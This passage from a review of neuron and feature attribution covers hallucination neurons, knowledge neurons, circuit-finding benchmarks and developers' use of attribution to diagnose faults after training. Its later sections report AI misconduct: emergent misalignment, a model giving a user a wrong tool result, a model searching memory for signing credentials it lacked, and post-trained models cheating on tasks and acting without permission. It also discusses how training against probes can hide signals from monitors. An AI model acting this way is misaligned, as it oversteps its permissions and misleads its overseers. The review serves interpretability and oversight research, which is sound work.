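In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) found that suppressing nine neurons in Gemma 3 4B caused a significant drop in trivia accuracy, from 49.6% to 47.2%. They take this as confirmation that the neurons have a causal role, but suppressing neurons that cause false answers should raise accuracy. Suppressing random neurons from the same layers lowered accuracy to 48.2%, so more than half of the drop may come simply from disturbing the model.

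Two differences in method might explain the direction of the effect. Cavus and colleagues kept every neuron with a non-zero weight, including any that predicted true answers, whereas Gao and colleagues kept only those with positive weights. Cavus and colleagues also counted refusals as wrong. If suppressing the neurons makes a model refuse more often, the model would look less accurate in their study and less compliant in Gao and colleagues' study.

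More importantly, the researchers found that 19 of the 22 neurons the classifier chose in Gemma across three datasets had a correlation above 0.7 in absolute value with some neuron it had not chosen. The classifier's penalty on absolute weights makes the choice between such neurons close to arbitrary. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation and the classifier needs a total weight of 1. Putting it all on one neuron gives a penalty of |1| + |0| = 1, and splitting it equally gives |0.5| + |0.5| = 1, so the choice depends on small accidents in the data. A penalty on squared weights would be lower for the split, at 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 instead of 1. When the researchers used such a penalty, at most a quarter of the original neurons ranked among the top ones.

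No neuron was selected for all three datasets, but the classifier trained on trivia still reached an AUROC of 0.868 on biomedical questions. A classifier can therefore work on new kinds of questions even when the selected neurons differ between datasets, because many neurons carry much the same information. Cavus and colleagues recommend testing separately whether neurons detect a behaviour and whether the behaviour is located in them.

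### The earlier case of knowledge neurons

An older claim about neurons and facts had similar problems. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for neurons that store individual facts in BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. They gave BERT sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is __" and scored each neuron with Integrated Gradients, using the probability of the correct answer as the output. For each of 27,738 facts, they kept the neurons that scored highly across several wordings, about four on average.

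As they write the formula, it moves only one neuron from zero to its actual activation and leaves the others alone:

score = n × ∫₀¹ P′(αn) dα = P(n) − P(0)

P is the probability of the correct answer as a function of that neuron's activation. Apart from numerical error, the score equals the effect of ablating that neuron alone, so it can miss neurons whose function other neurons can take over.

The interventions seemed to support the claim. Setting a fact's neurons to zero reduced the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Changing neurons chosen by raw activation had almost no effect. Editing the output vectors of a fact's neurons to replace the fact made the new answer the top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none for random neurons.

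But a successful edit does not show that the fact was stored where the edit took place, since an edit elsewhere might work just as well. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, using 652 facts that it could complete correctly. They located each fact by causal tracing, which scrambles the subject of a sentence and then restores the activations of a few layers to see whether the right answer returns. They then edited the fact at various layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and the location found by tracing added only 0.1 percentage points. The experiment tested whole layers, so it doesn't refute the claim about single neurons.

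In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) questioned whether the neurons hold knowledge. Using the same method on BERT, they found one neuron linked to the singular "this" and "that" and another linked to the plural "these" and "those". Grammatical number is not a fact about the world, so the method evidently does not find only neurons linked to facts. Suppressing the neurons shifted probabilities but rarely changed the model's top answer. They argue that MLP blocks store "token expression patterns", meaning regularities in how words occur together.

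The evidence since then is mixed. *Darkness Visible* (2026) applied the method to 20 prompts in another model and found many of the same neurons for almost every prompt, which would be strange if those neurons stored separate facts. Zeroing the top 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer by eight percentage points. The paper leaves open whether the same holds for BERT. But *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) identified neurons in Qwen2.5-7B that each respond to one person or place. Suppressing such a neuron made the model lose facts about that entity in particular, and activating it was often enough to make the model recall them. The effects were weaker and less consistent in other models, so single neurons may give access to some facts in some models, but not in general.

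### Necessary and sufficient neurons

Much of this dispute comes from confusing evidence that neurons are necessary for an output with evidence that they are sufficient for it. A set of neurons is necessary if switching the set off changes the output. It is sufficient if holding the set at chosen activations preserves the output while the rest of the input varies. Suppose a model answers "Paris" when neuron c detects a question about capitals and at least one of neurons a and b detects France. All three are active on the prompt "The capital of France is".

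| Neurons | Necessary | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| a | no | no |
| c | yes | no |
| a and b | yes | no |
| a and c | yes | yes |

Ablating a alone changes nothing, because b takes over. Holding a and c active guarantees "Paris", but so does holding b and c active, so neither pair is the only explanation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an experiment for each property. Copying activations from a normal run into a corrupted one tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying corrupted activations into a normal run tests whether the activations they replace are necessary to maintain it.

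*WASD* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) searches for small sufficient sets of units. The method alters a prompt in many ways, for example by deleting or replacing words, and counts a set as sufficient if fixing its activations preserves the next token in at least 90% of the altered prompts. The search goes through units in order of attribution, adds each one that improves this percentage, and stops at 90%. It then removes any unneeded units. In the example, it would return either a and c or b and c, leaving out the third neuron.

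In Gemma 2 2B, fixing an average of 1.53 units kept the model's sentiment judgement the same in 91.9% of altered prompts. When the model completed factual sentences, fixing an average of 2.82 units kept its answer the same in 92.6%. Fixing the ten units with the highest attributions did so in only 31.0% and 50.3% of prompts, respectively. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that a high attribution doesn't guarantee that a unit is necessary or sufficient for the model's output.

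However, they fixed each selected unit at 6.5 times the highest activation it had reached on the altered prompts. At that strength, a unit may force an answer it has little influence on in normal use. The units also belong to a substitute model built by Circuit Tracer, an attribution tool from Anthropic, so they resemble SAE features more than neurons. The results show that a few units can control an output, but they don't show that the model ordinarily relies on those units.

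Setting H-neurons to zero tests whether they are necessary for false answers, and Vaddi and Vaddi found almost no effect. Amplifying them tests whether they can produce the behaviour, and Gao and colleagues found a modest rise in compliance. Both results are compatible with H-neurons predicting false answers accurately, because a neuron's activity can indicate that the model is about to guess without causing the guess.

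### What they could tell someone watching training

A developer could run an H-neuron classifier on every checkpoint with a fixed set of questions. Reading a few neurons takes little compute, and once the classifier is built, the developer doesn't need to know the right answers. Results on base models suggest the same neurons could remain useful throughout later training. A rising score on familiar kinds of questions would be a reason to check the model's answers more closely.

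The scores are not directly comparable between checkpoints. Later training changes the overall size of activations, so Gao and colleagues did not trust their original threshold on base models and used AUROC instead. Computing AUROC requires answers already labeled true or false. Without a labeled sample from each checkpoint, a developer cannot tell whether a higher score reflects more false answers or just larger activations.

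A falling score is even harder to interpret. A correlation found on trivia questions doesn't establish that the selected neurons produce false answers, so they could become less active while the model invents facts as often as before. Training could also shift the signal to a correlated neuron that the classifier didn't choose. If developers rewarded a low score, as some have done with probes to reduce hallucination, training would favour such shifts. A low score on trivia would also be weak evidence about other subjects. When Vaddi and Vaddi applied their trivia classifiers to legal questions, the average AUROC was 0.582.

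## Learning which components and weight changes matter

Yu and colleagues found that fixing the ten units with the highest attributions was often not enough to keep a model's answer the same. *Matryoshka Attribution* uses gradient descent to search directly for the best ranking of units, rather than scoring each unit separately. It defines the best ranking as the one that preserves the behaviour with the fewest units. Arora and colleagues at Stanford named the method after Russian nesting dolls because each circuit it finds contains all the smaller ones.

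### An ordering learned by gradient descent

The method gives every component an adjustable score. A component can be an attention head, a neuron, an SAE feature or a connection between two parts of the model. All scores start at zero, and the model's own weights stay frozen. Each training step goes like this:

1. Draw a budget k at random, between 1 and one less than the number of components.
2. Draw a pair of contrasting inputs, such as "The parents" and "The parent", with the right continuation for each.
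3. Turn the scores into a mask with the formula mᵢ = σ(sᵢ + c). Here sᵢ is the score of component i, σ again gives a value between 0 and 1, and c is whatever constant makes the mask values add up to k.
4. Run the model on the first input, but replace each activation with a blend: mᵢ × (activation in this run) + (1 − mᵢ) × (activation on the contrasting input).
5. Measure how strongly the model still prefers the first input's answer, usually as a difference between two logits, and adjust all the scores by one gradient step to strengthen that preference.

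After training, only the order of the scores matters. To get a circuit of 50 components, one keeps the 50 with the highest scores and replaces the activations of all the others with their values on the contrasting input.

Suppose four components have scores of 3, 1, −1 and −3. The mask values for the three possible whole-number budgets are as follows, with small rounding errors in the sums:

| Budget | c | A (3) | B (1) | C (−1) | D (−3) |
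|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.12 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 2.12 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.29 |

If B has an activation of 10 on the first input and 2 on the second, a budget of 1 gives it an activation of 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4. Every mask value rises with the budget, but the order of the values never changes, so one set of scores has to work for circuits of all sizes. Older mask-learning methods need an extra penalty to keep the circuit small and a new training run for each size.

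The gradient shows what the scores learn. Under plain gradient descent, a component's score changes in proportion to

mᵢ(1 − mᵢ) × (effect of restoring component i − average effect)

The effect is the usual product of an activation difference and a gradient, but measured in the partly replaced model. The factor mᵢ(1 − mᵢ) is largest when mᵢ is near 0.5, which is where components are close to the cutoff for inclusion in the circuit. With a budget of 2, the factor is about 0.20 for B and C and 0.05 for A and D, so the step mostly affects how B and C are ranked relative to each other.

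At the first step all scores are equal, so every mask value is the budget k divided by the number of components. A random budget therefore picks a random point on the straight line between the two inputs' activations. Arora and colleagues prove that the first step, averaged over budgets, gives each component a score proportional to a form of Integrated Gradients, minus the average over all components. This form gives the middle of the line more weight than the ends. Later steps differ from Integrated Gradients because the low-ranked components are by then mostly switched off, and the gradients measure the effects of the other components in their absence.

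This helps when neurons are redundant. In the min(1, h₁ + h₂) example, activation times gradient gave h₁ and h₂ a score of 0, the same as h₃, which had no effect on the output. With a budget of 1, the mask starts at ⅓ for each neuron, so the output starts at ⅔. Restoring h₁ or h₂ raises the output and restoring h₃ does not, so h₁ and h₂ move ahead of h₃ in the ranking.

But h₁ alone is then a perfectly faithful circuit, and the training objective doesn't reward completeness. The researchers also tried a reversed objective, which replaces the top-ranked components and rewards a switch to the contrasting answer. Each objective did better on the test that matched it. A supervisor therefore needs one ranking to disable a behaviour and another to find which components are enough to produce it.

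### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

RelP's tie with a plain gradient method came from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, created it because researchers often tested new methods with measures of their own choosing, which made the results hard to compare. Its circuit track covers 12 combinations of model and task, leaving out models that cannot do the task:

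| Task | Example | Models | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Whom John gave an apple to, after he and Mary went to the store | Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, GPT-2 small | 4 |
| Addition and subtraction | The sum of 13 and 25 | Llama | 2 |
| Multiple choice | The colour of a box that the question calls brown | Llama, Gemma, Qwen | 3 |
| Easier school science | Multiple-choice questions | Llama, Gemma | 2 |
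| Harder school science | Multiple-choice questions | Llama | 1 |

The benchmark fixes the contrasting input for every question because that input partly defines the task. For example, if the contrasting input replaces a name with a random one, the circuit has to prefer the right name to a random name, which is a different task from choosing between Mary and John. A hidden test set discourages tuning to the public questions. For the names task, this set uses names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

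Each entry to the benchmark is a ranking or a series of circuits. The benchmark measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's components or connections to all of them, and plots it against size. The main score, CPR, is the area under this curve. A second score, CMD, is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, so it also penalises circuits that favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does.

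When Arora and colleagues wrote their paper, Matryoshka Attribution ranked first on the official leaderboard for circuits made of connections, with an average CPR of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. It led on all 12 pairs, by 45.9% to 343%. For circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, it averaged 2.06 on the public test set and, on all 12 pairs, beat every method that used a single training run. A version without the learning scored 1.33 on the validation questions, about the same as Integrated Gradients, so most of the improvement comes from the learning.

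*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition based on the benchmark, found that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects also improved the rankings. The benchmark's second track, for locating particular concepts inside a model, bears on the dispute over SAEs. There, Mueller and colleagues found SAE features no better than the plain coordinates of the activation vectors.

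### What a high score measures

A circuit that matched the full model perfectly at every size would have a CPR of about 1. A score of 5.6 means that, averaged over circuit sizes, the circuits favoured the right answer more than five times as strongly as the full models did. This can happen because some components reduce a model's preference for the right answer. If one part of a model adds 6 to the logit difference and another subtracts 4, the full model's difference is 2. If an empty circuit has a difference of 0, a circuit with only the first part has a difference of 6 and a faithfulness of 6/2 = 3. Ranking the opposing part last therefore raises CPR, even though the model uses that part.

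Arora and colleagues themselves criticise CPR. Because the logit difference has no upper limit, very high faithfulness at some circuit sizes can hide poor faithfulness at others. The score also favours large circuits. Those with 50% to 100% of the components get half of the weight, while those with less than 1%, the only ones a person might be able to understand, get about a hundredth. Even a random ordering of the components scores about 0.25, because its faithfulness stays close to 0 until the circuit includes half of them and then rises to 1 as the rest are added, which gives a triangle with an area of ½ × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25.

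The researchers therefore added a measure called Compactness. It is the share of test pairs on which the circuit still prefers the right answer, averaged over sizes on a logarithmic scale, so that going from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as going from 10% to 100%. The results for single neurons in Llama 3.1 8B show how much the choice of measure matters. They are averages over eight tasks, four on verb agreement and four on arithmetic:

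| Ranking | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka, all budgets equally likely | 6.22 | 0.56 |
| Matryoshka, small budgets more likely | 3.90 | 0.62 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.47 | 0.60 |
| Activation × gradient | 1.49 | 0.48 |
| DBM, an older mask-learning method | 4.76 | 0.25 |
| Random | 0.25 | 0.02 |

With the same amount of computation, Integrated Gradients does better on Compactness than the standard version of Matryoshka Attribution and only slightly worse than the version that favours small budgets. Integrated Gradients is the older method, but it is still a reasonable choice for finding a small set of neurons that keeps the answer right.

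A high CPR also doesn't guarantee that a ranking has found the neurons that matter. For the four arithmetic tasks, Feucht and colleagues had already identified important neurons in layer 18 by intervening on them. Integrated Gradients and Matryoshka Attribution both ranked these neurons highly. DBM did no better than chance at finding them, although its CPR on the addition task was 3.55, compared with 0.99 for Integrated Gradients. Matryoshka Attribution also fell to chance level with one optimiser setting at its usual value. Anyone using the method on a new model would need some known cases to check the settings against.

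The researchers made a similar comparison in a toy network where they knew which connections were real. The network had to predict 128 outputs from 128 inputs but had only 16 hidden units, so it also acquired many accidental connections. A variant of Integrated Gradients was best at recovering the real ones. Matryoshka Attribution was best at choosing connections that kept the error low, and removing some of the accidental ones brought the error below that of the trained network. Choosing connections this way is useful for improving a network, but a supervisor wants an account of the network as it is, including the parts that make its answers worse.

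The objective can be changed to suit that purpose. When Arora and colleagues trained the scores to reproduce the full model's output probabilities instead of maximising the logit difference, CPR on a set of ten tasks fell from 1.67 to 0.98, close to the value for a perfect match, while compactness stayed at 0.52. So the version that scores highest on the leaderboard is probably not the one to use for supervision, and the alternative seems to have little downside.

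### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves that conservation, which researchers often give as a reason to trust attributions, can make them useless for a common purpose. The paper is about input features, but its argument also applies to neurons if we treat a layer's activations as the input to the rest of the network.

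The theorem covers every method that satisfies conservation and linearity, including Integrated Gradients. Linearity means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. The theorem also assumes that the baseline lies outside the small range of values the user is asking about, and that the class of possible models includes many piecewise linear functions. Ordinary ReLU networks meet the second condition.

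Under these assumptions, no test based only on the attributions can beat random guessing, in the worst case over all models in the class, at determining how the output responds to small changes in a feature. For example, the test may be meant to determine whether the output rises or falls when the feature increases, or whether it responds at all.

An example with one neuron shows why. Suppose the neuron's activation is 0 at the baseline and 1 on the actual input. In network A, the output equals the activation. In network B, the output rises twice as fast, peaks at 1.5 when the activation is 0.75, and then falls, passing through 1 when the activation is 1. Both outputs go from 0 to 1, so conservation requires both attributions to be 1. Yet increasing the activation slightly would raise the output of A and lower the output of B. The plain gradient distinguishes the two networks, since it is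 1 in A and −2 in B, but it has no such advantage for larger changes.

A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often the problem occurs in trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested the methods on eight standard datasets and found that they can fail on average too. They recommend defining the question precisely, then answering it by running the model many times with the feature changed.

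*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) notes that the theorem relies on complex functions with many linear pieces, and proves that standard attributions also fail for very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It also gives a positive result for attributions to groups of features, which supports treating groups as units.

### Does a learned ordering escape the theorem?

Arora and colleagues argue that the theorem doesn't apply to Matryoshka Attribution, for two reasons. The first is that the method has neither of the two properties, conservation and linearity. Conservation fails because adding 100 to every score changes neither the mask nor the order, so the sum of the scores has no meaning. Linearity fails because a component on its own has no others to be ranked against, and its score stays at zero.

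This is correct, but it only shows that the theorem's assumptions don't hold. A random ordering of the components also lacks conservation, and it is no better than guessing.

The two networks can be used to test whether a learned ordering does any better on the question the theorem addresses. Suppose each network has a second neuron, with an activation of 0 on the contrasting input and 1 on the actual input, that contributes half its activation to the output. With two components the budget is always 1, so raising one neuron's mask value lowers the other's. Training pushes the first neuron's mask value towards 1 in network A and to 0.75 in network B, where the output peaks. The first neuron therefore ranks above the second in both networks, even though increasing the first neuron's activation would have opposite effects in A and B. Evaluating the circuits would not reveal this difference either,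 because it only sets the first neuron to 0 or 1, where A and B agree.

Their other reason, which they consider more important, is that the method directly optimises the user's chosen task, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. This is convincing for the task it optimises, finding the components that preserve a behaviour when the rest come from a contrasting input. A supervisor can check the result on new inputs without trusting any theory of attribution. But the ordering doesn't show, for example, what would happen if a neuron became slightly more active during the next stage of training.

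### Finding the weight changes behind a new behaviour

The same procedure can compare two checkpoints instead of two inputs. Every weight has a value before and after some stage of training, and the mask determines how much of the change to include:

blended weight = weight before + mask × (weight after − weight before)

If a weight went from 0.2 to 0.5, a mask value of 0.5 keeps half of that change, giving 0.35. The researchers score groups of weights, such as all those leading into one neuron, rather than individual weights, so the result can still be read in terms of neurons. They then use gradient descent to learn which groups of changes to keep first to preserve whatever the user has chosen to measure.

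Arora and colleagues applied this to emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in general. For example, a model trained to give misleading medical advice may also give harmful answers to questions unrelated to medicine. A developer who finds this may want to know whether the same weight changes cause both behaviors.

The researchers trained several chat models on datasets of 7,200 examples each. Two of the datasets contained harmful medical or financial advice. The others taught harmless habits, which can spread to other prompts in the same way and are easier to measure. These habits included writing in capitals, using British spelling, talking like a pirate, and answering French questions in German, which can lead the model to answer English questions in German too. For each trained model, the researchers used the loss on the training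 examples to learn an order for the weight changes. They then added the changes to the original model in that order and measured its behaviour on prompts like those used in training and on other prompts.

Only 0.1% of the weight changes produced almost all of the improvement on held-out examples, but a smaller share of the improvement on training examples, which was partly memorisation. Less than 1% of the changes was enough to restore the intended behaviour, but its spread to other prompts usually required more. For some datasets, keeping only a very small set of changes preserved the intended behaviour and almost eliminated the spread.

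This result did not hold for every model and dataset. In Qwen 2.5 14B, harmful medical advice and harmful answers to other questions appeared together as the researchers added more of the weight changes. The same happened with capital and lower-case letters in Gemma 2 9B. If the result held generally, a developer could keep what a training stage was meant to teach and undo the side effects.

Even the successful cases don't show which changes caused the spread. The scores were trained on the fine-tuning loss, so the ordering reflects what helps the model fit the training examples. The spread could depend on particular lower-ranked changes, or on the total size of the change. One test would be to shrink all the changes equally until the intended behaviour only just survived. If the spread also disappeared, the choice of weights would matter less than it seems. Another test would be to train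 a second ordering on the unwanted behaviour.

The method can also use a judge's ratings of the model's replies as its objective, so the behaviour doesn't have to be a single token or a fixed text. In one such experiment, the researchers concluded that a small share of the weight changes accounts for why two Llama chat models tend to refuse harmful requests.

### Checking a model after a training stage

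A developer could use this kind of comparison when tests after a training stage reveal a new behaviour, such as flattery. The developer would write a set of prompts, choose a way to score the replies, and learn which of the stage's weight changes the behaviour depends on. Undoing those changes would test the attribution. If the flattery disappeared and the model's other abilities remained, the attribution would have correctly identified changes that contributed to the flattery. If the flattery persisted, other changes could also produce it.

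Both checkpoints are fixed, so training can't distort the measurement. The scores start from zero each time and only their order is meaningful, so a drop from 3 at one checkpoint to 2 at the next doesn't show that a component has become less important.

The main limitation is that someone must already have named the behaviour and found a way to score it. Developers therefore can't use the method to find a problem nobody has thought to look for. The method also inherits the judge's errors. If a judge scores confident falsehoods as good answers, the method will find the weight changes that raise that judge's scores. Once the outputs have revealed a problem, the method shows where in the weights it arose and whether it can be separated from what the training stage was meant to teach.

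Arora and colleagues also suggest training a model together with its attribution scores to make it depend on fewer components. The weights would then no longer be frozen, so training could change the model to suit the scores.

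## Developers' use of attribution to explain what training produced

OpenAI and Anthropic have each used attribution to find out why one of their models had a particular fault after training. Neither company used the attribution scores to train a model in these cases. Each company chose its own cases, ran the analysis and judged the result, so the findings are self-reported.

OpenAI's earlier method, like the comparison of weight changes, needed a model from before the fault appeared. The researchers compared the activations of SAE features before and after harmful fine-tuning. In GPT-4o, they found a feature for a "misaligned persona" that had become more active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes several features related to helpful assistants that had become less active.

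*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) points out two weaknesses of this approach. The features whose activations change most may not be the ones that cause the fault, and the method requires two closely related models, one with the fault and one without. The paper replaces the change in activation with an attribution score that needs only the faulty model.

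### Comparing two completions of one prompt

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to a harmful reply on one run and a harmless one on the next. The method uses such pairs:

1. Run the faulty model on a prompt several times, and keep one reply that shows the fault and one that doesn't.
2. Record the activation vector a of a middle layer at each token of the prompt. Also compute the average vector ā over a wide range of other prompts.
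3. For each reply, compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to a. The loss is low when the model considers the reply probable.
4. Score every feature at every token of the prompt with the formula below, where d is the feature's direction, and average over the tokens.
5. Subtract the harmless reply's score from the harmful reply's, average over many pairs, and keep the 100 features with the largest difference.

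score = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

This is activation times gradient with the feature's average activation as the baseline. It estimates how much less probable the reply would become if the feature were set to its average. OpenAI typically uses an SAE with two million features, so ablating them one at a time would take at least two million runs of the model per reply.

The direction d has one weight for each coordinate of the residual stream. An earlier MLP neuron with activation n and output vector w adds n × (w · d) to the reading. An SAE feature is therefore a weighted group of neurons, plus contributions from the attention blocks and the token itself.

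Three invented features show what the score selects for:

| Feature | Activation above average | Slope of loss, harmful reply | Slope of loss, harmless reply | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 − (−0.4) = 1.4 |
| B | 10 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 1.0 − 1.0 = 0 |
| C | 0 | −2.0 | 2.0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

Feature B is the most active, but it makes both replies more probable by the same amount. Amplifying feature C would be the most effective way to produce harmful replies, but C is no more active than usual on this prompt, so it didn't contribute. Only feature A both differs from its average activation and favours the harmful reply. Dupre la Tour and Mossing likewise distinguish gradients, which show what could cause a reply, from attributions, which estimate what did cause it.

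Both replies follow the same prompt, so the activations on the prompt are identical and only the gradients differ. The score can't detect a feature that becomes active only after the reply begins.

### What attribution found that activation differences did not

The researchers tried the method on two models, each with a different fault. One showed emergent misalignment after training on inaccurate health advice. The other sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. They used 35 pairs of replies for the first model and 148 for the second.

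They then steered with each of the top 100 features by attribution, suppressing it in the faulty model or amplifying it in a separate model without the fault, and had GPT-5 grade the new replies. They did the same for the 100 features with the largest activation differences. In both cases, the attribution list contained more features that changed the behaviour, and the average change was larger. They also compared against the typical effect of steering with random features, a control that several of the earlier neuron studies lacked.

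The same feature ranked first on the attribution lists for both faults, misalignment and undesirable validation. The researchers named it the "provocative" feature, and the words it promotes most include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable". Amplifying it in a model without the fault raised misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other feature on either list. Flattering a user and giving malicious advice do not obviously share a cause, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing call the overlap surprising.

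Those two figures show that the feature is enough to produce the faults, but not that the faulty models depended on it. Testing that would require suppressing this particular feature and measuring the effect. A model steered towards violent rhetoric may also get a high misalignment grade for its tone alone, though tone is less likely to explain the validation result.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing acknowledge that the score is a poor estimate where the output has levelled off, as it had in the min(1, h₁ + h₂) example. Steering the top 100 features can reveal which ones the score overrates, but not which ones it underrates, because those fall outside the top 100 and aren't tested. Someone also had to notice the fault first and sort the replies into good and bad.

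### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A ranked list doesn't show how one feature leads to another. Anthropic uses attribution graphs for this, and they usually rely on transcoders. An SAE rebuilds the same activations that it reads. A transcoder reads the input h of an MLP block and predicts the block's output:

features z = f(W₁h + b₁)

predicted output = W₂z + b₂

Training makes the prediction accurate while keeping most entries of z at zero. The transcoder can then replace the MLP block. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, builds what it calls a replacement model this way, using a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature can add to the output of later blocks as well as its own. Each transcoder feature does what many neurons do together in the original block, so it too amounts to a weighted group of neurons. But the transcoder learned this grouping by imitating the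 block, and the block itself may combine its neurons differently.

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build the graph. The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features and the most likely next tokens. Freezing the attention patterns and the normalisation at their values on this prompt, as in RelP, makes the input to each feature a weighted sum of the earlier nodes. One backward pass from a feature then gives the exact direct effect of every earlier node on it. For example, if an earlier feature has an activation of 3 and each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the later feature's input, the connection has a strength of 1.5. Researchers repeat this for every node, then prune the weak connections and group similar features by hand.

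The graph also contains error nodes for whatever the transcoders fail to predict. If much of the output comes from error nodes, the graph may miss the important mechanism. As in RelP, freezing the attention means the graph cannot show why the model attended to a particular word. Arora and colleagues found the same kinds of steps in plain neurons for the Dallas question, so the general approach does not depend on transcoders.

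### A model that works out 24 and writes 48

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a behaviour that Anthropic calls "answer thrashing". In a geometry problem during training, the model repeatedly worked out that a triangle's area was 24 cm² but wrote 48. "I keep writing 48 by accident", it wrote in its reasoning. Its final response derived 24 correctly and then gave 48 as the answer.

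The cause seems to have been a wrong label. The correct answer was 24, but training had given a higher reward for 48. Using an attribution graph, the researchers traced the answer "48" back to a "say 48" feature already active while the model was reading the problem. They also used an activation oracle, a version of the model trained to describe activation vectors in words. The oracle's description of a token in the problem statement included "the standard answer is 48". Both results suggest that the model recognised the problem and had memorised the wrong answer.

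A supervisor could have guessed much of this without looking inside the model, because the contradiction was in the text and the wrong label was in the training data. The graph adds information about where the answer came from. The model might have made a slip late in its reasoning or copied a 48 it had written earlier, but the graph shows a feature active from the problem statement onwards, which is evidence against either being the whole explanation. Anthropic does not report suppressing the feature to see whether the model would then write 24, and the graph covers a single transcript. In its later card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimates that answer thrashing had become about 70% less common, but this doesn't show that the graph led to the improvement.

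### A misreported tool result

The second graph in the Opus 4.6 card concerns possible deception. In a test, the researchers gave the model a tool that returned 492 for a problem whose answer is 491. The model told the user that the tool had returned 491. Features related to bugs and deception were active in the transcript, so the researchers first suspected that the model was misrepresenting the result on purpose.

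The attribution graph showed two competing routes to the answer. One ran from the tool's result through a feature for numbers ending in 92. The other, stronger route ran from the question through a feature for numbers ending in 91. The model had already computed an answer from the question before calling the tool, and Anthropic concludes that it inserted this earlier answer and did not intend to deceive.

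The deception features became active only after the model had written 491. At the next token, the activation oracle's description mentioned a deceptive response. When the researchers had the model write the user's next message, it produced replies such as "hmm, are you sure?". The researchers infer that the model registered the discrepancy after writing the number, though it did not correct it.

This case shows how a graph can change the interpretation. A list of active features would have supported the accusation, and only the order of events and the connections between features suggested a milder explanation. But that explanation depends on the model attending to its earlier computation instead of the tool's result, and a standard attribution graph does not explain why a model attends where it does. The absence of deception features before the answer is weak evidence against deception,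 because the dictionary may lack the relevant feature. The milder explanation also favors Anthropic, the model's developer, although Anthropic published the evidence against it.

### Following features through training

In the work described in the Mythos Preview card, from April 2026, researchers trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. In some cases, they used gradients to score how much the SAE's features contributed to an output. They also monitored the features during reinforcement learning, the stage in which the model tries tasks and training reinforces the successful attempts. The card doesn't list attribution graphs among its recurring methods.

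Anthropic regularly sampled transcripts from this stage and recorded the peak activation of features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking. It flagged transcripts in the top 1% relative to a reference set, used Claude to filter out uninteresting cases such as fiction, and had people review the most worrying ones. In one transcript, the model had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active as it did so. The solution was valid, so a reward based only on the result would have reinforced a workaround that the model represented as wrong.

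Anthropic says it sometimes fixed training problems found this way but never used the activations as a direct training signal. The activations still had some influence on training, because fixing a faulty task changes what the model learns. This creates much weaker pressure toward activations that look harmless than rewarding low activations at every update would.

Steering showed that even a well-labelled feature can be hard to interpret. In one episode, an early version of Mythos Preview lacked the credentials to sign some code and searched the computer's memory for them. Suppressing a feature for "unsafe and risky code" made the model use ordinary means instead. Moderately amplifying the same feature also reduced the searching, because the model more often refused the task as unsafe. In some other settings, slight amplification increased the bad behaviour, while stronger amplification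 reduced it. An attribution score based on a single slope would not capture such a reversal.

The researchers then tried to explain how post-training, the stage that turns the pretrained model into an assistant, had changed such behaviour. They took transcripts with misaligned actions, cut each one off just before the action, and had both the pretrained and the final model continue it. The final model cheated on tasks and acted without permission more often than the pretrained model, but it was slightly less likely to deceive or take destructive actions. The researchers could not attribute these changes to particular features. A feature's effect on behaviour often changed during post-training, so a rise or fall in its activation did not explain much. In some cases, they had more success searching the training data for phrases or commands typical of the behaviour.

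This result also affects how to interpret a simpler analysis in both companies' work, which looks for the features whose activations change most between checkpoints. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that features for uncertainty and factual accuracy became more active on honesty tests. The researchers had trained the SAE on one checkpoint and checked that it reconstructed activations from others about as well. That supports using the same SAE across checkpoints, but it doesn't establish that an "accuracy" feature still has the same effect on the model's answers.

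### A signal that training erases

A reading can also disappear from the model altogether, even if nobody trains against it. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, followed one through training with a linear probe, so this is evidence about whether information is present and not about whether the model uses it. The probe predicts which of a model's next-token predictions will be worse than its confidence suggests:

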